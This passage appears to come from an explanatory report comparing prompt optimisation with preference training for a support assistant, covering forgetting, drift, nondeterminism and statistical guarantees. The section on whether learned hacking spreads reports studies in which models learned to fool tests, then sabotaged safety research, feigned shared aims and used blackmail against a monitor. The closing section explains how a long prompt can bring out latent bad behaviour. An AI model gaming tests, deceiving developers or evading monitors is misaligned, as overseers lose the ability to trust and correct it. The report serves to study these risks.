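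Later evidence is mixed. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) also found less forgetting and less disruption to the model's internal circuits with reinforcement learning, but the model learned the new task more slowly. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) tested the link between KL divergence and forgetting. Larger divergence went with more forgetting on one dataset, but often with less on another. Both results are weak because each correlation used only six data points. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026) examines losses within a single reinforcement learning run and finds that replaying earlier successful attempts helps the model keep a wider range of solutions.

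Shenfeld and colleagues rewarded correct answers rather than preferred ones, so their result applies to preference training only by analogy. The analogy is closer for PPO with a reward model, which trains on the model's own replies, than for DPO, which usually learns from a fixed set of replies. A frozen model can't forget in this sense. A bad prompt can make it perform worse, but its old abilities return when the developer removes the prompt.

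### Does learned hacking spread?

More worryingly, a model that learns to cheat on its training tasks may also misbehave elsewhere. The best-known evidence is a November 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic. According to *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), the researchers used reinforcement learning to train models on coding tasks whose tests the models could fool. The models learned to fool the tests, and then also sabotaged safety research, reasoned about harmful goals and pretended to share their developers' aims.

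Jose and Stastny reproduced the spread in Llama 3.3 70B, an open model. They gave it 103 programming problems with incorrect tests, so that an honest solution would fail, and included hints about how to cheat. In runs where the model learned to cheat, it did so almost every time by the end, and its misalignment scores rose as the cheating began. The scores did not rise in runs where it never learned to cheat. The measures included whether the model would use blackmail to stop a monitoring system or frame a colleague for a trading violation.

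Yudelson and Ivanov got a different result in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*. They trained two open models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120B, on a wider variety of coding tasks that allowed cheating. Both learned to cheat, and GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning first. The cheating carried over to some unfamiliar tests, including a chess match in which the model could tamper with the game. But on six tests of wider misconduct from the Anthropic study, both models showed almost no misconduct, except on one test that Kimi sometimes failed even before training.

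It's unclear why the results differ. Anthropic first trained its models on documents describing the cheats, which may have led them to associate cheating with bad character. But Jose and Stastny found misconduct without such documents, although they provided hints. Yudelson and Ivanov suggest that a model that needs many different cheats may learn a set of tricks instead of a general disposition. They also accept that they may not have trained for long enough. Both of their models became broadly misaligned after supervised fine-tuning on bad examples, so neither was immune to misalignment. Yudelson and Ivanov describe a partial reproduction by the UK's AI Security Institute as in between, with consistent cheating but only occasional misconduct.

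The wording of the prompt during training may also matter. Jose and Stastny repeated their runs with a system prompt that called cheating acceptable in this setting, a technique known as inoculation prompting. The model still learned to cheat, but its misalignment scores stayed close to those of models that had not learned to cheat. Training the model beforehand on documents with the same message made it speak more favourably of cheating, but it then became more misaligned than models that had not seen the documents.

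All these experiments rewarded models for passing programmatic tests, so they don't establish that exploiting a preference-trained reward model has the same effect. They also don't test whether a prompt that encourages a frozen model to cheat makes it misbehave in other ways. Still, they give developers a reason to test for unrelated misconduct after finding a reward hack.

### Side effects of a prompt

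Optimising a prompt can reduce variety too. In *When Reasoning Narrows the Move*, Sha, Tan and Simchi-Levi (2026) had language models play variants of noughts and crosses, where a program can calculate the best moves. They used GEPA to improve the prompt for a frozen Qwen3 8B, then counted the different sequences of moves in 200 games against a simple opponent. The original prompt produced 96 and the optimised one produced 6. Against a perfect player, the optimised prompt produced 2.

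The model settled on a few lines of play without finding the best ones. Better players do repeat good moves, and the new prompt did raise the model's rating, but the model still played much worse than a program that looks only one move ahead. The score depended only on results, so nothing in the search favoured varied play. This is one prompt from one search, but it shows that freezing the weights doesn't guarantee varied outputs.

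Sha and colleagues also trained the same model to imitate one optimal move for each position, and its play became less varied as well. The usual remedy is to raise the temperature setting, which makes the model's choices more random. Raising it from 0.3 to 0.8 increased the original model's variety by 0.73 on their measure but the trained model's by only 0.09. They didn't run this test with the optimised prompt, so it isn't clear whether a higher temperature would add as little variety there. However, a developer could restore the original variety by deleting the prompt.

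### What builds up over repeated rounds

Companies usually optimise an assistant more than once as new products and complaints arrive, and each round starts from the result of the last. Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi (2026) tested repeated optimisation in *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?*, using difficult tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0, in which an agent works through a computer's command line. They ran GEPA on 12 tasks with GPT-5.5, tested the result on those tasks plus 10 new ones, and then ran GEPA again on all 22.

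| Stage | Lines in the prompt | Original 12 tasks | All 22 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before optimisation | 5 | 62.5% | 56.8% |
| After the first round | 103 | 70.8% | 54.5% |
| After the second round | 195 | not reported | 72.7% |

The first round helped on the tasks it used but not on the larger set. The new text consisted of named lessons about individual tasks, and some of it appeared to be details copied from those tasks. The same could happen to the support assistant if each round added a paragraph about last month's complaints.

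The drop in success rate below the original prompt's is less certain than the growth in length. Wang and colleagues ran each task twice, so the optimised prompt's 54.5% and the original's 56.8% differ by one success in 44 attempts. On the 10 new tasks alone, their figures imply about 7 successes in 20 attempts with the optimised prompt and 10 with the original. That difference suggests poor transfer but could easily be chance. The copied details are better evidence that the optimised prompt had overfitted.

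They compared GEPA with their own company's optimiser, RELAI-VCL, which rejects any change that breaks a task the agent could already do. RELAI-VCL scored 72.7% on all 22 tasks after the first round and 77.3% after the second. It could edit tools and code, whereas GEPA could edit only the prompt, so the rule against regressions may not explain the whole difference. Rerunning old tests before accepting a change is still a sensible precaution with any optimiser.

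A prompt's growth is a problem in itself if the model stops following parts of it. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) tested five models with between 10 and 160 program-checkable rules at once. Adherence declined as the number of rules increased and had reached its lowest level by 80 rules. A 195-line prompt doesn't necessarily contain 195 rules, but a developer who keeps adding lessons should expect some earlier ones to lose their effect.

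Repeated training has a similar problem, except that the older lessons are in the weights. In *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained image-and-text models on five recent tasks in sequence, including navigation, geometry and financial charts. Standard reinforcement learning caused substantial forgetting of earlier tasks. They argue that previous studies made reinforcement learning look safer than it is by using old benchmarks, which the models may already have seen, or a narrow range of tasks.

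They also explain why the usual KL penalty didn't prevent the forgetting. Developers calculate it on questions from the current task. If the support company trains its assistant on returns and then on deliveries, the penalty in the second round limits changes to answers about deliveries. It says little about answers on returns. What matters for those is the divergence on the old task, for which Luo and colleagues prove a limit:

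$$|\text{change in average reward on the old task}| \le B\sqrt{\frac{H\,D}{2}}.$$

Here $B$ is the difference between the highest and lowest possible rewards, $H$ is the maximum number of tokens in a reply, and $D$ is the average KL divergence per token on the old task, measured over the old model's replies. With rewards from 0 to 1 and replies of up to 200 tokens, a divergence of 0.0001 per token limits the change to 0.1. At 0.01 per token the limit is 1, which is already the largest change possible. The formula therefore supports keeping the model very close to its old behaviour, but it gives no useful limit after a moderate change.

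Developers often no longer have the old data needed to measure $D$. Luo and colleagues instead find the weights that moved most during earlier tasks and discourage further changes to them, which reduced forgetting in their tests. Guarding against forgetting is easier with prompt optimisation if the company keeps its old test cases, because the optimiser can rerun them on each new prompt without training anything.

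### Fading over a conversation

Even when nobody edits the prompt or the weights, an instruction's effect can weaken as a conversation gets longer. *SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) simulated 50-turn conversations using instructions from real users, such as avoiding pronouns. A judge checked whether each reply followed every instruction still in force. The table shows how far accuracy fell between the first turn and the last.

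| Instructions | Average of 11 models | Best model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|
| One, given at the start | 26% | up to 12% |
| Three, given at the start | 38% | 25% |
| Up to three, added over time | 63% | 40% |

The 63% comes partly from fading and partly from having more instructions to follow by the end. When users replaced an old instruction with a new one, accuracy returned to about its first-turn level and then declined again, often faster than before.

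Canaverde and colleagues put the instructions in the user's messages, but companies normally put their rules in the system prompt. *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (2026) includes a small test of system-prompt instructions. The system prompt told a model with 1.5 billion weights to answer only in French, while the user kept asking in English for the next chapter of a story. The French share was 90% at first and 81% to 87% in later turns. The model stayed in French throughout 78% of the 32 conversations. Increasing the model's attention to the system prompt seemed to help, but the sample was too small to be sure.

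Fading tends to be worse when users push against the instruction. *IHDec* (2026) reports that models followed system instructions least often in longer conversations where the user had contradicted those instructions twice. In *Constraint Adherence in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (2026), the share of Gemini Flash-Lite's runs with poor adherence under pressure rose from 42% at the first turn to 79% at the second and 87% by the fifth. GPT-5.4's share never exceeded 21%. Both models could still recall the constraint when asked, so a model can break a rule without having lost track of it. A customer who keeps demanding an exception could therefore get the support assistant to break the returns policy, even if its prompt states the policy perfectly.

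Behaviour trained into the weights doesn't depend on text from many turns earlier, but there is only limited evidence that this makes it less likely to fade. *DIAL* (2026) trained a method for steering a model towards a chosen concept and tested it over ten turns. When the concept was specified only once, the method preserved it better than a prompt did, but its score still fell to 0.75 by the tenth turn. A version trained with earlier conversation turns included scored between 1.33 and 1.49 throughout. Training may therefore reduce fading if the examples include long conversations, but the preference pairs in many datasets are short exchanges.

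A simpler remedy for prompts is to repeat the instruction. In *DIAL*'s tests, when every method restated the concept at each turn, combining the prompt with the trained steering gave the best results. Repetition uses more tokens and may not help if the model can state the rule but still doesn't follow it. Fading ends with the conversation, whereas a side effect of training carries over to the next one.

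### When the model itself changes

A frozen model stays frozen only while the same version remains available. A company that downloads an open model can keep its weights indefinitely, but one that pays for access to a commercial model depends on the provider, which may withdraw a version or direct the same model name to a newer one. A change of version would change the probabilities of the replies even if the prompt stayed the same.

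An optimised prompt may lose its benefit when the model changes, because the search chose wording that worked on a particular model. In *Two-Stage Prompt Optimization for Few-Shot Relation Extraction*, Chakma, Surdeanu and Blanco (2026) tested this with Qwen3 4B and Gemma 3 4B on the task of identifying how two people, places or organisations in a sentence are related. After an ordinary prompt search, their method used the model's gradients to find influential phrases and replace them. Only 3 of 8 refined prompts brought an improvement when moved to the other model.

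GEPA's prompts transferred better. Those written for Qwen3 8B gave GPT-4.1 Mini most of the gain it got from prompts written for it. The kind of edit probably explains much of the difference. GEPA wrote out task facts and strategies, which another model can also use. Chakma and colleagues made small wording changes that depended on one model's internal calculations, and one of these changes produced the phrase "query inquery sentence". A statement of the company's returns policy should be more useful to a new model than a phrase that happened to raise the old model's score.

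Both experiments moved prompts between model families. Successive versions from one provider may be more alike, but the goblin case shows that they can also differ in unplanned ways. A developer who tuned a coding prompt on GPT-5.4 would have had no reason to include an instruction about goblins until GPT-5.5 was released.

A model change is a bigger problem for preference training than for prompt optimisation, because the company would have to repeat the training, although it could reuse its preference data and perhaps its reward model. But if the company runs an open model on its own machines, nobody else can replace that model, whether the company trained it or optimised a prompt for it. Control over the version then matters more than which method the company used.

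### Going back

Restoring an old prompt affects only the applications that use it, but restoring a checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) affects every product that shares the model. To keep the rest of the training, a developer could instead try to train away the unwanted behaviour, at the risk of new side effects.

Restoring an old prompt or checkpoint doesn't undo everything the drift may have affected. An old prompt can't bring back a model that the provider has withdrawn, and restoring a checkpoint doesn't remove outputs from another model's training data, as may have happened with the goblins and GPT-5.5. Drift caused by a prompt could also spread this way if a company used the prompt's outputs to fine-tune a smaller model. Before training a model on any outputs, a developer should record which prompt and model version produced them, so that it can find and remove the affected examples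 later.

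## What can be guaranteed about consistency

An assistant can answer the same question well in the morning and badly in the afternoon, even if nobody changes its prompt, weights or version. Developers can measure how often this happens and, under some assumptions, put a limit on it.

### Average success and repeated success

Suppose the support assistant gives an acceptable reply 90% of the time. If every question has the same 90% chance of success, the assistant has about a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of answering a given question acceptably five times in a row. If it instead always succeeds on nine questions in ten and always fails on the rest, it will pass the same test on 90% of questions.

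Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, turn this distinction into two measures. Write $A_q$ for the chance that a model succeeds on question $q$ when someone words it in a randomly chosen way. Then

$$\text{Reliable@}k=\mathbb{E}_q\big[A_q^k\big],\qquad \text{Access@}k=\mathbb{E}_q\big[1-(1-A_q)^k\big].$$

Reliable@$k$ is the probability that all $k$ tries succeed, and pass@$k$ is the probability that at least one does. With an average success rate of 90%, Reliable@5 must be between 59% and 90%, and the two support assistants are at those limits.

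Which assistant is better depends on how the company uses it. If an employee checks each reply and can ask for another, the first assistant almost always produces something usable within five tries, while the second fails on a tenth of questions no matter how many times it is asked. If replies go straight to customers who may ask again, the second gives fewer contradictory answers. Its failures are also easier to find and fix, because they happen every time.

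Models with nearly the same average success often differ in consistency. Faghih and colleagues compared 118 pairs of models whose average success differed by at most two points. In 53% of the pairs, one model was more likely to succeed at least once in five tries, while the other was more likely to succeed all five times.

### How consistent current models are

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. The questions form 136 families, each with one original and three close variants that change details such as names or layout. Each model answered every question six times.

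The chance that four tries would all be correct was estimated from the six answers. A model that gets five of the six right scores 83% for a single try but 33% for four, because only 5 of the 15 possible sets of four answers leave out the wrong one. The strictest measure requires four correct tries on each of the four questions in a family, or 16 in total.

| Model | One try | Four tries at one question | All 16 tries in a family |
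|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

The five best models averaged about 97% on single tries and 85.8% on the strictest measure. If every try had the same independent chance of failing, the second figure would be about 60%. The actual score is higher because failures cluster on particular questions. Across all 18 models, about half the shortfall came from questions a model got wrong all six times, and the rest from questions it got right only sometimes.

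Failing one question was only a weak sign that a model would fail the others in the family. When one of the 12 best models failed any question in a family, it usually failed just one and answered the other three correctly every time. A developer who tests only one version of each question could easily miss such a failure.

These failure rates don't describe everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that had already made at least one model fail. They also didn't use a system prompt or compare training methods. The results show how much inconsistency remains in leading models, but not whether prompt optimisation or preference training reduces it more.

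### Why temperature zero is not enough

Setting the temperature to zero makes a model choose the most probable token at every step, without a random draw, but the same prompt can still produce different replies. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces this mainly to the way servers process several customers' requests in a batch.

Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition matters. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 leaves it there. Adding the two 4s first gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. A server may split long sums differently depending on the batch size, which depends on how many other people are using the service. These differences are tiny, but if two tokens are almost equally probable, they can change which one ranks first, and every later token then follows from a different text.

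Thinking Machines asked a large Qwen3 model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different replies. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

Batch-invariant inference adds the numbers for each request in the same order whatever the size of the batch, so batch size no longer changes the replies. With it, all 1,000 replies were identical. The main drawback is slower processing. In a test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26. *CoRun* (2026) reports that batch-invariant operations can reduce the number of requests a server handles by up to 74%. More recent software has reduced the slowdown. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports delays per token of 1.04 to 1.17 times the normal ones, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times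 for existing deterministic modes.

Customers of commercial models usually can't set the temperature to zero. In *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models*, Suzuki (2026) sent the same 70 requests to seven commercial models, each through two services, five times a day on two days. Each request asked the model to label a requirement as satisfied, not satisfied or impossible to determine. All 14 deployments gave varying outputs, and 12 changed at least one label. Eight rejected a temperature of zero, and four accepted the setting but, according to the provider's documentation, ignored it. Claude Haiku 4.5, the only model that ran at temperature zero, changed its label within a day on 4 of the 70 requests through one service and on none through the other.

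Suzuki also ran Gemma 4 31B, an open model, on his own server with eight programs sending requests at once. Without batch invariance, the output varied on 58 of the 70 requests, and the label varied on 5. Turning on batch invariance eliminated all the variation and made the run take 18% longer. Since only this server setting changed, the result is strong evidence that batching caused the variation.

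Reproducibility also matters for training. Thinking Machines found that small numerical differences between the software that generates rollouts and the software that updates the weights could make a reinforcement learning run collapse. The run stayed stable when both produced identical results, or when the algorithm corrected for the difference. Xin and colleagues also report that a GRPO run collapsed with standard settings but not with theirs.

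Batch invariance guarantees the same output only for identical input on the same hardware and software. If the support assistant invents a grace period, it will repeat that error whenever these conditions hold.

### Rephrased questions

Customers rarely ask for the same thing in the same words. To compare the effect of wording with that of chance, Faghih and colleagues gave four models seven wordings of each question and drew five answers to each wording. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and benchmark, answers to different wordings differed in correctness more often than repeated answers to the same wording. On a test of common misconceptions, Qwen3 8B's answers differed in correctness on 6.6% of repeats and 17.2% of rewordings. Deterministic inference would remove the differences between repeats but not those between rewordings.

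Higher accuracy doesn't always mean more consistency. When Faghih and colleagues switched on Qwen3 8B's reasoning mode, its accuracy on MMLU rose by 6.2 points, but the share of questions it answered correctly in every wording fell by 4.4 points. They also found, across 20 prompt optimisations with GEPA and MIPROv2, that optimising a prompt can make answers to some questions more dependable and answers to others less so, with little sign of this in the overall score. They didn't examine preference training.

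Optimising a prompt on only one wording of each question does little to ensure good replies to other wordings. The company could include several wordings of each question and score the question by its worst reply. Preference training could use a similar score, so this change to the cases and scoring doesn't favour either method.

### Picking a winner

Optimisation also makes it harder to know whether a measured success rate is accurate. Suppose a search produces 20 prompts that all have a true success rate of 60%, and tests each on its own set of 50 cases. Chance alone typically moves each measured rate by about 7 points. On average, the best of the 20 will score about 73%, 13 points above its true rate. This selection bias would be the same if developers were choosing among 20 checkpoints from a training run.

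Two standard results give a safe margin. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that an average of independent scores between 0 and 1 is far from its true value. A union bound adds up that chance over all the candidates. Together, they guarantee with probability $1-\delta$ that every one of $N$ candidates, tested on $n$ cases, satisfies

$$\text{true failure rate}\le\text{measured failure rate}+\sqrt{\frac{\ln N+\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

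For 20 prompts, 50 cases and 95% confidence, the margin is about 25 points, so a measured success rate of 73% shows only that the true rate is at least 48%. If the company then tests the winning prompt alone on 500 new cases, $N$ is 1 and the margin falls to about 5.5 points.

The formula assumes that the test cases are independent draws from the same source as future questions, and that the candidates were fixed before anyone looked at the results. GEPA violates the second assumption because it uses validation scores to choose which prompts to rewrite next. A fresh test set avoids the problem as long as nobody uses its results to continue the search.

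Repeating a test on the same cases doesn't replace testing on new ones. Dumitrescu and colleagues ran their AIME prompt five times and give a 95% interval of 48.7% to 52.7%, which reflects variation between runs. The formula gives a margin of about 22 points for the expected accuracy on new problems of the same kind, because the test has only 30 problems.

### Guarantees from the prompt itself

An optimiser that uses scores to choose new prompts can't list its candidates in advance, but a developer could take $N$ to be the number of all prompts it might have written. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a prompt of 20 tokens, $\ln N$ is about 216, and the margin on 500 training cases is 47 points. For a 200-token prompt, the margin would be more than 100 points, so the bound would guarantee nothing.

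PAC-Bayes theory, which bounds the error of learned predictors, gives a better result by treating some prompts as more plausible than others. Akinwande, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding prompt engineering may not require rethinking generalization*, measure plausibility with a language model. If $P(p)$ is the probability that this model gives to the text of prompt $p$, then with probability $1-\delta$

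$$\text{true error}\le\text{training error}+\sqrt{\frac{\ln\frac{1}{P(p)}+\ln\frac{n}{\delta}+2}{2n-1}}.$$

For a prompt with $\ln P(p)=-40$, 500 training cases give a margin of 23 points at 95% confidence. A natural sentence gets a tighter guarantee than a strange string of the same length because it has a higher probability under $P$.

The guarantee holds only if the training cases are independent and come from the same source as future cases. The developer must also choose the language model that supplies $P$ without looking at the training cases, and the frozen model must not have been trained on them. This last condition is hard to check when the cases come from a public benchmark.

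Akinwande and colleagues tested the idea on image classifiers that match pictures to short descriptions of each category. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, they could guarantee an error of at most 32%, within 6 points of the measured error. Comparable earlier guarantees for networks with trained weights allowed errors of 93% or more. Prompts allow tighter guarantees because there are far fewer plausible prompts than settings of the weights. But the comparison takes the pre-trained image model as given and doesn't involve preference training.

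ImageNet has more than a million training images, while a support company may have a few hundred cases. In *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025) tried to make the guarantee useful for samples that small. They gave the language model that supplies $P$ a description of the task, which made sensible prompts more probable. They also used a prior learned from data, which their theorem allows if the developer learns it from one part of the sample and counts only the remaining cases towards the guarantee. The theorem also assumes that extreme losses are rare, which is always true of scores between 0 and 1.

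The task was to detect hate speech with Gemini 2.0 Flash. The last column gives the guaranteed upper bound on error at 90% confidence, adjusted as if each prompt had been tested on the same number of cases.

| Prompt | Prior | Training error | Test error | Guaranteed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Does this input contain hate speech?" | No description | 20.0% | 14.5% | 81.8% |
| A long definition, optimised for accuracy | Task description | 8.7% | 14.1% | 95.3% |
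| "Is this hate speech?", optimised for the guarantee | Task description | 13.1% | 11.2% | 46.8% |
| "Does this statement contain hate speech? (Yes/No)", optimised for the guarantee | Learned from data | 13.3% | 10.4% | 58.7% |

The long definition had the lowest training error but did worse on the test than the two short prompts optimised for the guarantee. That fits the theory, although the test errors are close together and come from a single task. Even the best guarantee, an error bound of 46.8%, is only slightly better than guessing between two answers.

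These bounds are loose for the detailed prompts that GEPA writes. If a 500-token prompt has an average log-probability of −1.5 per token, the margin on 500 training cases is 87 points. Testing the finished prompt on 500 fresh cases gives a margin of 5.5 points, regardless of the prompt's length, so the company should usually save some cases for that test.

### Limiting the worst replies

A good average can hide a few terrible replies. Zollo, Morrill and colleagues (2023), in *Prompt Risk Control*, let a developer choose which part of the results to control. Their method takes a list of prompts and a validation set, calculates an upper limit on the chosen risk for each prompt, and returns only the prompts whose limit is acceptable. If $\hat P$ is the set it returns and $R(p)$ the true risk of prompt $p$, the guarantee is

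$$\Pr\big(R(p)\le\alpha\ \text{for every } p\in\hat P\big)\ge 1-\delta.$$

In the paper's example, a company has five instructions and five demonstrations, which make 25 possible prompts. It wants 95% confidence that at least 92.5% of replies have a toxicity score below 0.05. The method returns any prompts that meet this condition, and the company picks the most helpful of them. Other versions of the method limit the average loss among the worst-served customers or the inequality between groups.

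The guarantee assumes that losses have a fixed range and that validation cases come from the same distribution as the questions the assistant will face. Zollo and colleagues extend some of their bounds to cases where the two distributions differ. They also require that nobody has modified the model without the developer's knowledge. The loss can come from a language-model judge, but the guarantee then covers the judge's score and not the harm itself.

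The method uses only outputs and scores, so the candidates don't have to be prompts. A company could use it in the same way to choose among trained checkpoints.

### What a message leaves out

Testing cannot recover information the assistant never receives. *On the Limits of Prompt-Conditioned Language Models as General-Purpose Solvers* (Mguni, Ma and Wang, 2026) proves that some errors remain even with unlimited data and perfect optimisation.

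The first result applies when the model receives too little information to tell apart tasks that need different answers. In one example, a patient's pain can take any value from 0 to 1, but the patient reports it as a whole number from 1 to 10. All pain levels between 0.30 and 0.40 produce the same report, so the model's best prediction is 0.35, which can be off by up to 0.05 however well the model is trained or prompted. Similarly, a customer who writes "my order is wrong" may want a refund or a replacement.

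The second result applies when safety rules exclude the answer the user needs. If a patient has a 90% chance of needing urgent care but the rules cap the stated probability at 60%, the answer will be at least 30 percentage points too low, even if the model's assessment of the case is perfect.

These limits apply to prompting alone, but preference training would not necessarily remove them. A trained model that receives the same vague message can't tell the two customers apart either, and it may have learned its safety rules through training. Mguni and colleagues suggest giving the system more information, for instance through images or an external memory. The support assistant could also look up the order or ask the customer a question.

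### Guarantees from a limit on KL divergence

For preference training, theory offers a different kind of guarantee, based on how far the outputs have moved. Wahi supposes that the scorer's error, the proxy score minus true quality, always lies within a range of width $M$. If the KL divergence of the new behaviour from the old is $D$, then

$$|\text{change in average scorer error}|\le M\sqrt{\frac{D}{2}}.$$

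Pinsker's inequality guarantees that the probability moved from some replies to others is at most $\sqrt{D/2}$, where $D$ is the KL divergence. This shift can change the average of a quantity with range $M$ by at most $M\sqrt{D/2}$. With $M=1$ and $D=0.08$, the average error changes by at most 0.2.

This limits the added scorer error but does not guarantee quality. Suppose training raises the support assistant's average score from 0.70 to 0.80, and the scorer originally overrated it by 0.05. The scorer could now overrate it by as much as 0.25, so true quality could have fallen from 0.65 to 0.55.

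If the score runs from 0 to 1 and $M=1$, the formula can never prove that quality improved, because proof would require the score to rise by more than 0.2 and the same inequality limits the rise to 0.2. If the company knew that the errors spanned no more than 0.5, the added error would be at most 0.1, and a rise of 0.15 in the score would mean a true gain of at least 0.05. In practice, $M$ is hard to know because it covers every possible reply, including those nobody has seen.

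The divergence also has to be small for the limit to be useful. Preference training on the headphones replies produced a divergence of 0.30, which gives a limit of 0.39 with $M=1$. At the weaker penalty, the divergence was 2.02 and the limit just over 1, which is more than the errors could change anyway.

### When a KL penalty fails

The inequality is useless if a scorer's errors have no upper limit. A small KL divergence may then allow a huge rise in the score without any improvement in the replies. This happens when the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that very large errors are not rare enough. In the invented example below, training makes one extremely rare, worthless reply slightly more common.

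| Starting probability | Amount of overrating | New probability | KL divergence | Rise in average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10⁶ | 10³ | 1% | 0.082 | 10 |
| 1 in 10¹² | 10⁶ | 0.1% | 0.020 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10²⁴ | 10¹² | 0.01% | 0.0045 | 100 million |

In each successive row, the divergence falls and the score rises sharply. At least 99% of the replies are as good as before, so true quality hardly changes. A training algorithm that subtracts a KL penalty from the reward would still select these changes over any real improvement, because the false reward far exceeds the penalty.

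The penalty works better when the scorer's errors are smaller. If the scorer overrated the one-in-a-million reply by 14 instead of 1,000, raising that reply's share to 1% would increase the average score by only 0.14.

The example doesn't show that real reward models make such extreme errors. But a learned reward has no natural maximum, whereas a rubric score between 0 and 1 can't overrate a reply by more than 1. Developers can cap a learned reward so that the inequality applies again, but below the cap the scorer can still give bad replies higher scores than good ones.

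### Selection and edit limits

Best-of-n selection comes with its own limit on KL divergence. Wahi credits Beirami and colleagues with the bound

$$D\le\ln n-\frac{n-1}{n}.$$

The limit is 0.19 for two candidates, 0.64 for four and 2.05 for twenty. With $M=1$, the added scorer error is therefore at most 0.31 for two candidates and 0.56 for four. From twenty candidates onwards, the inequality no longer rules out any amount of added error.

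Selection can return a reply only if it appears among the $n$ candidates, so no reply can become more than $n$ times as likely as before. With two candidates, a one-in-a-million reply has at most two chances in a million. In the first row of the heavy-tailed example, training made such a reply 10,000 times as likely with a divergence of only 0.082. Limiting the average divergence therefore protects against rare disasters much less than keeping the number of candidates small.

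Limiting the number of edits to a prompt gives no such protection, since changing "Reply in English" to "Reply in French" alters almost every reply. Wahi adds that one edit can replace a large block of text and that small edits can add up over successive rounds.

An edit limit reduces overfitting because it leaves fewer prompts to choose from. If the optimiser may change one word in a 200-word prompt to any of 1,000 alternatives, it has 200,000 options. The margin on 500 cases is then about 12 points, even if the optimiser reacts to every score. This margin describes how far the measured score is likely to drop on new cases, not how much the replies have changed.

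The error inequality applies to the frozen model as it does to a trained one if a developer can see token probabilities and measure the KL divergence that a new prompt causes.

### What a test on fresh cases certifies

For most companies, a test on fresh cases is more useful than these bounds on the optimisation process. The company freezes the whole system, draws new cases, and counts failures. It doesn't need to know whether prompt optimisation or preference training produced the system, how long the prompt is, or how far the outputs have moved.

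An assistant that passes every test case may still fail on others. If its true failure rate were 1%, it would still pass 300 independent cases about 5% of the time. Passing all 300 therefore supports a failure rate below about 1%, at 95% confidence. At a rate of 1%, 100,000 customer questions could produce 1,000 bad replies. To support a rate below 0.1%, the company would need about 3,000 cases without a failure.

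A consistency test needs a stricter definition of failure. The company could draw 300 questions, write four versions of each, ask every version four times, and count a question as a failure if any of its 16 replies is bad. If no question failed, the result would support the claim that fewer than 1% of questions produce a bad reply under this test. It would not support a claim that fewer than 0.1% of replies are bad, because replies to the same question tend to succeed or fail together, so the 4,800 replies are not independent cases.

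A guarantee of consistency based on a test covers only the kinds of input in that test. A result from an ordinary week may not hold during a holiday sale, and a result from short conversations may not hold for long ones.

The certificate also depends on the judge. If the judge misses half of all real failures, a perfect score on 300 cases supports a true failure rate below 2%, not 1%. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found low agreement between verdicts from prompts that worded the same judging task differently. The company should therefore freeze the judge's model and prompt before the test and compare a sample of its verdicts with human ones.

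The result holds only for the version of the system that the company tested. In Suzuki's tests, Gemini 3.8 Flash gave the same labels in all five runs each day, but one or two labels changed between days even though the model's name stayed the same. On his own server, outputs also changed with the type of processor and the scheduling settings. A company that can't keep the model version and these settings fixed has to repeat the test regularly, whether it improved the assistant by optimising the prompt or by preference training.

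### Behaviour that a prompt can bring back

Customers who try to break the assistant send different kinds of input from ordinary customers, so good results on ordinary questions are weak evidence of how it will respond to these customers. There is a theoretical argument that a suitable prompt can bring out any behaviour that a model still has some probability of producing.

In this argument, the model is treated as a mixture of a good writer and a bad one. The bad writer starts with a small probability, say 0.1%. Each sentence in the prompt changes the odds, because the model continues the text as whichever writer was more likely to have produced it. If the bad writer is three times as likely as the good one to write each sentence, each sentence triples the odds of the bad writer. The bad writer's probability reaches 69% after seven sentences and 98% after ten.

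Preference training can make the starting probability very small, but its exact optimum only rescales probabilities, so it never reduces one to zero. Reducing the starting probability from 0.1% to one in a billion would raise the number of sentences needed to reach a 98% probability from 10 to 23. A system prompt adds text typical of the good writer, which the user's text then has to outweigh.

The argument holds only if the model behaves like such a mixture, some text can distinguish the two writers, and the prompt can be long enough. Real models may meet these conditions only roughly, and the argument doesn't show that an attacker could easily find the right text. A limit on message length or a separate check on replies could also block the attack. But neither optimising the prompt nor training on preferences guarantees that the assistant will never invent a grace period for a customer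 determined to get one.
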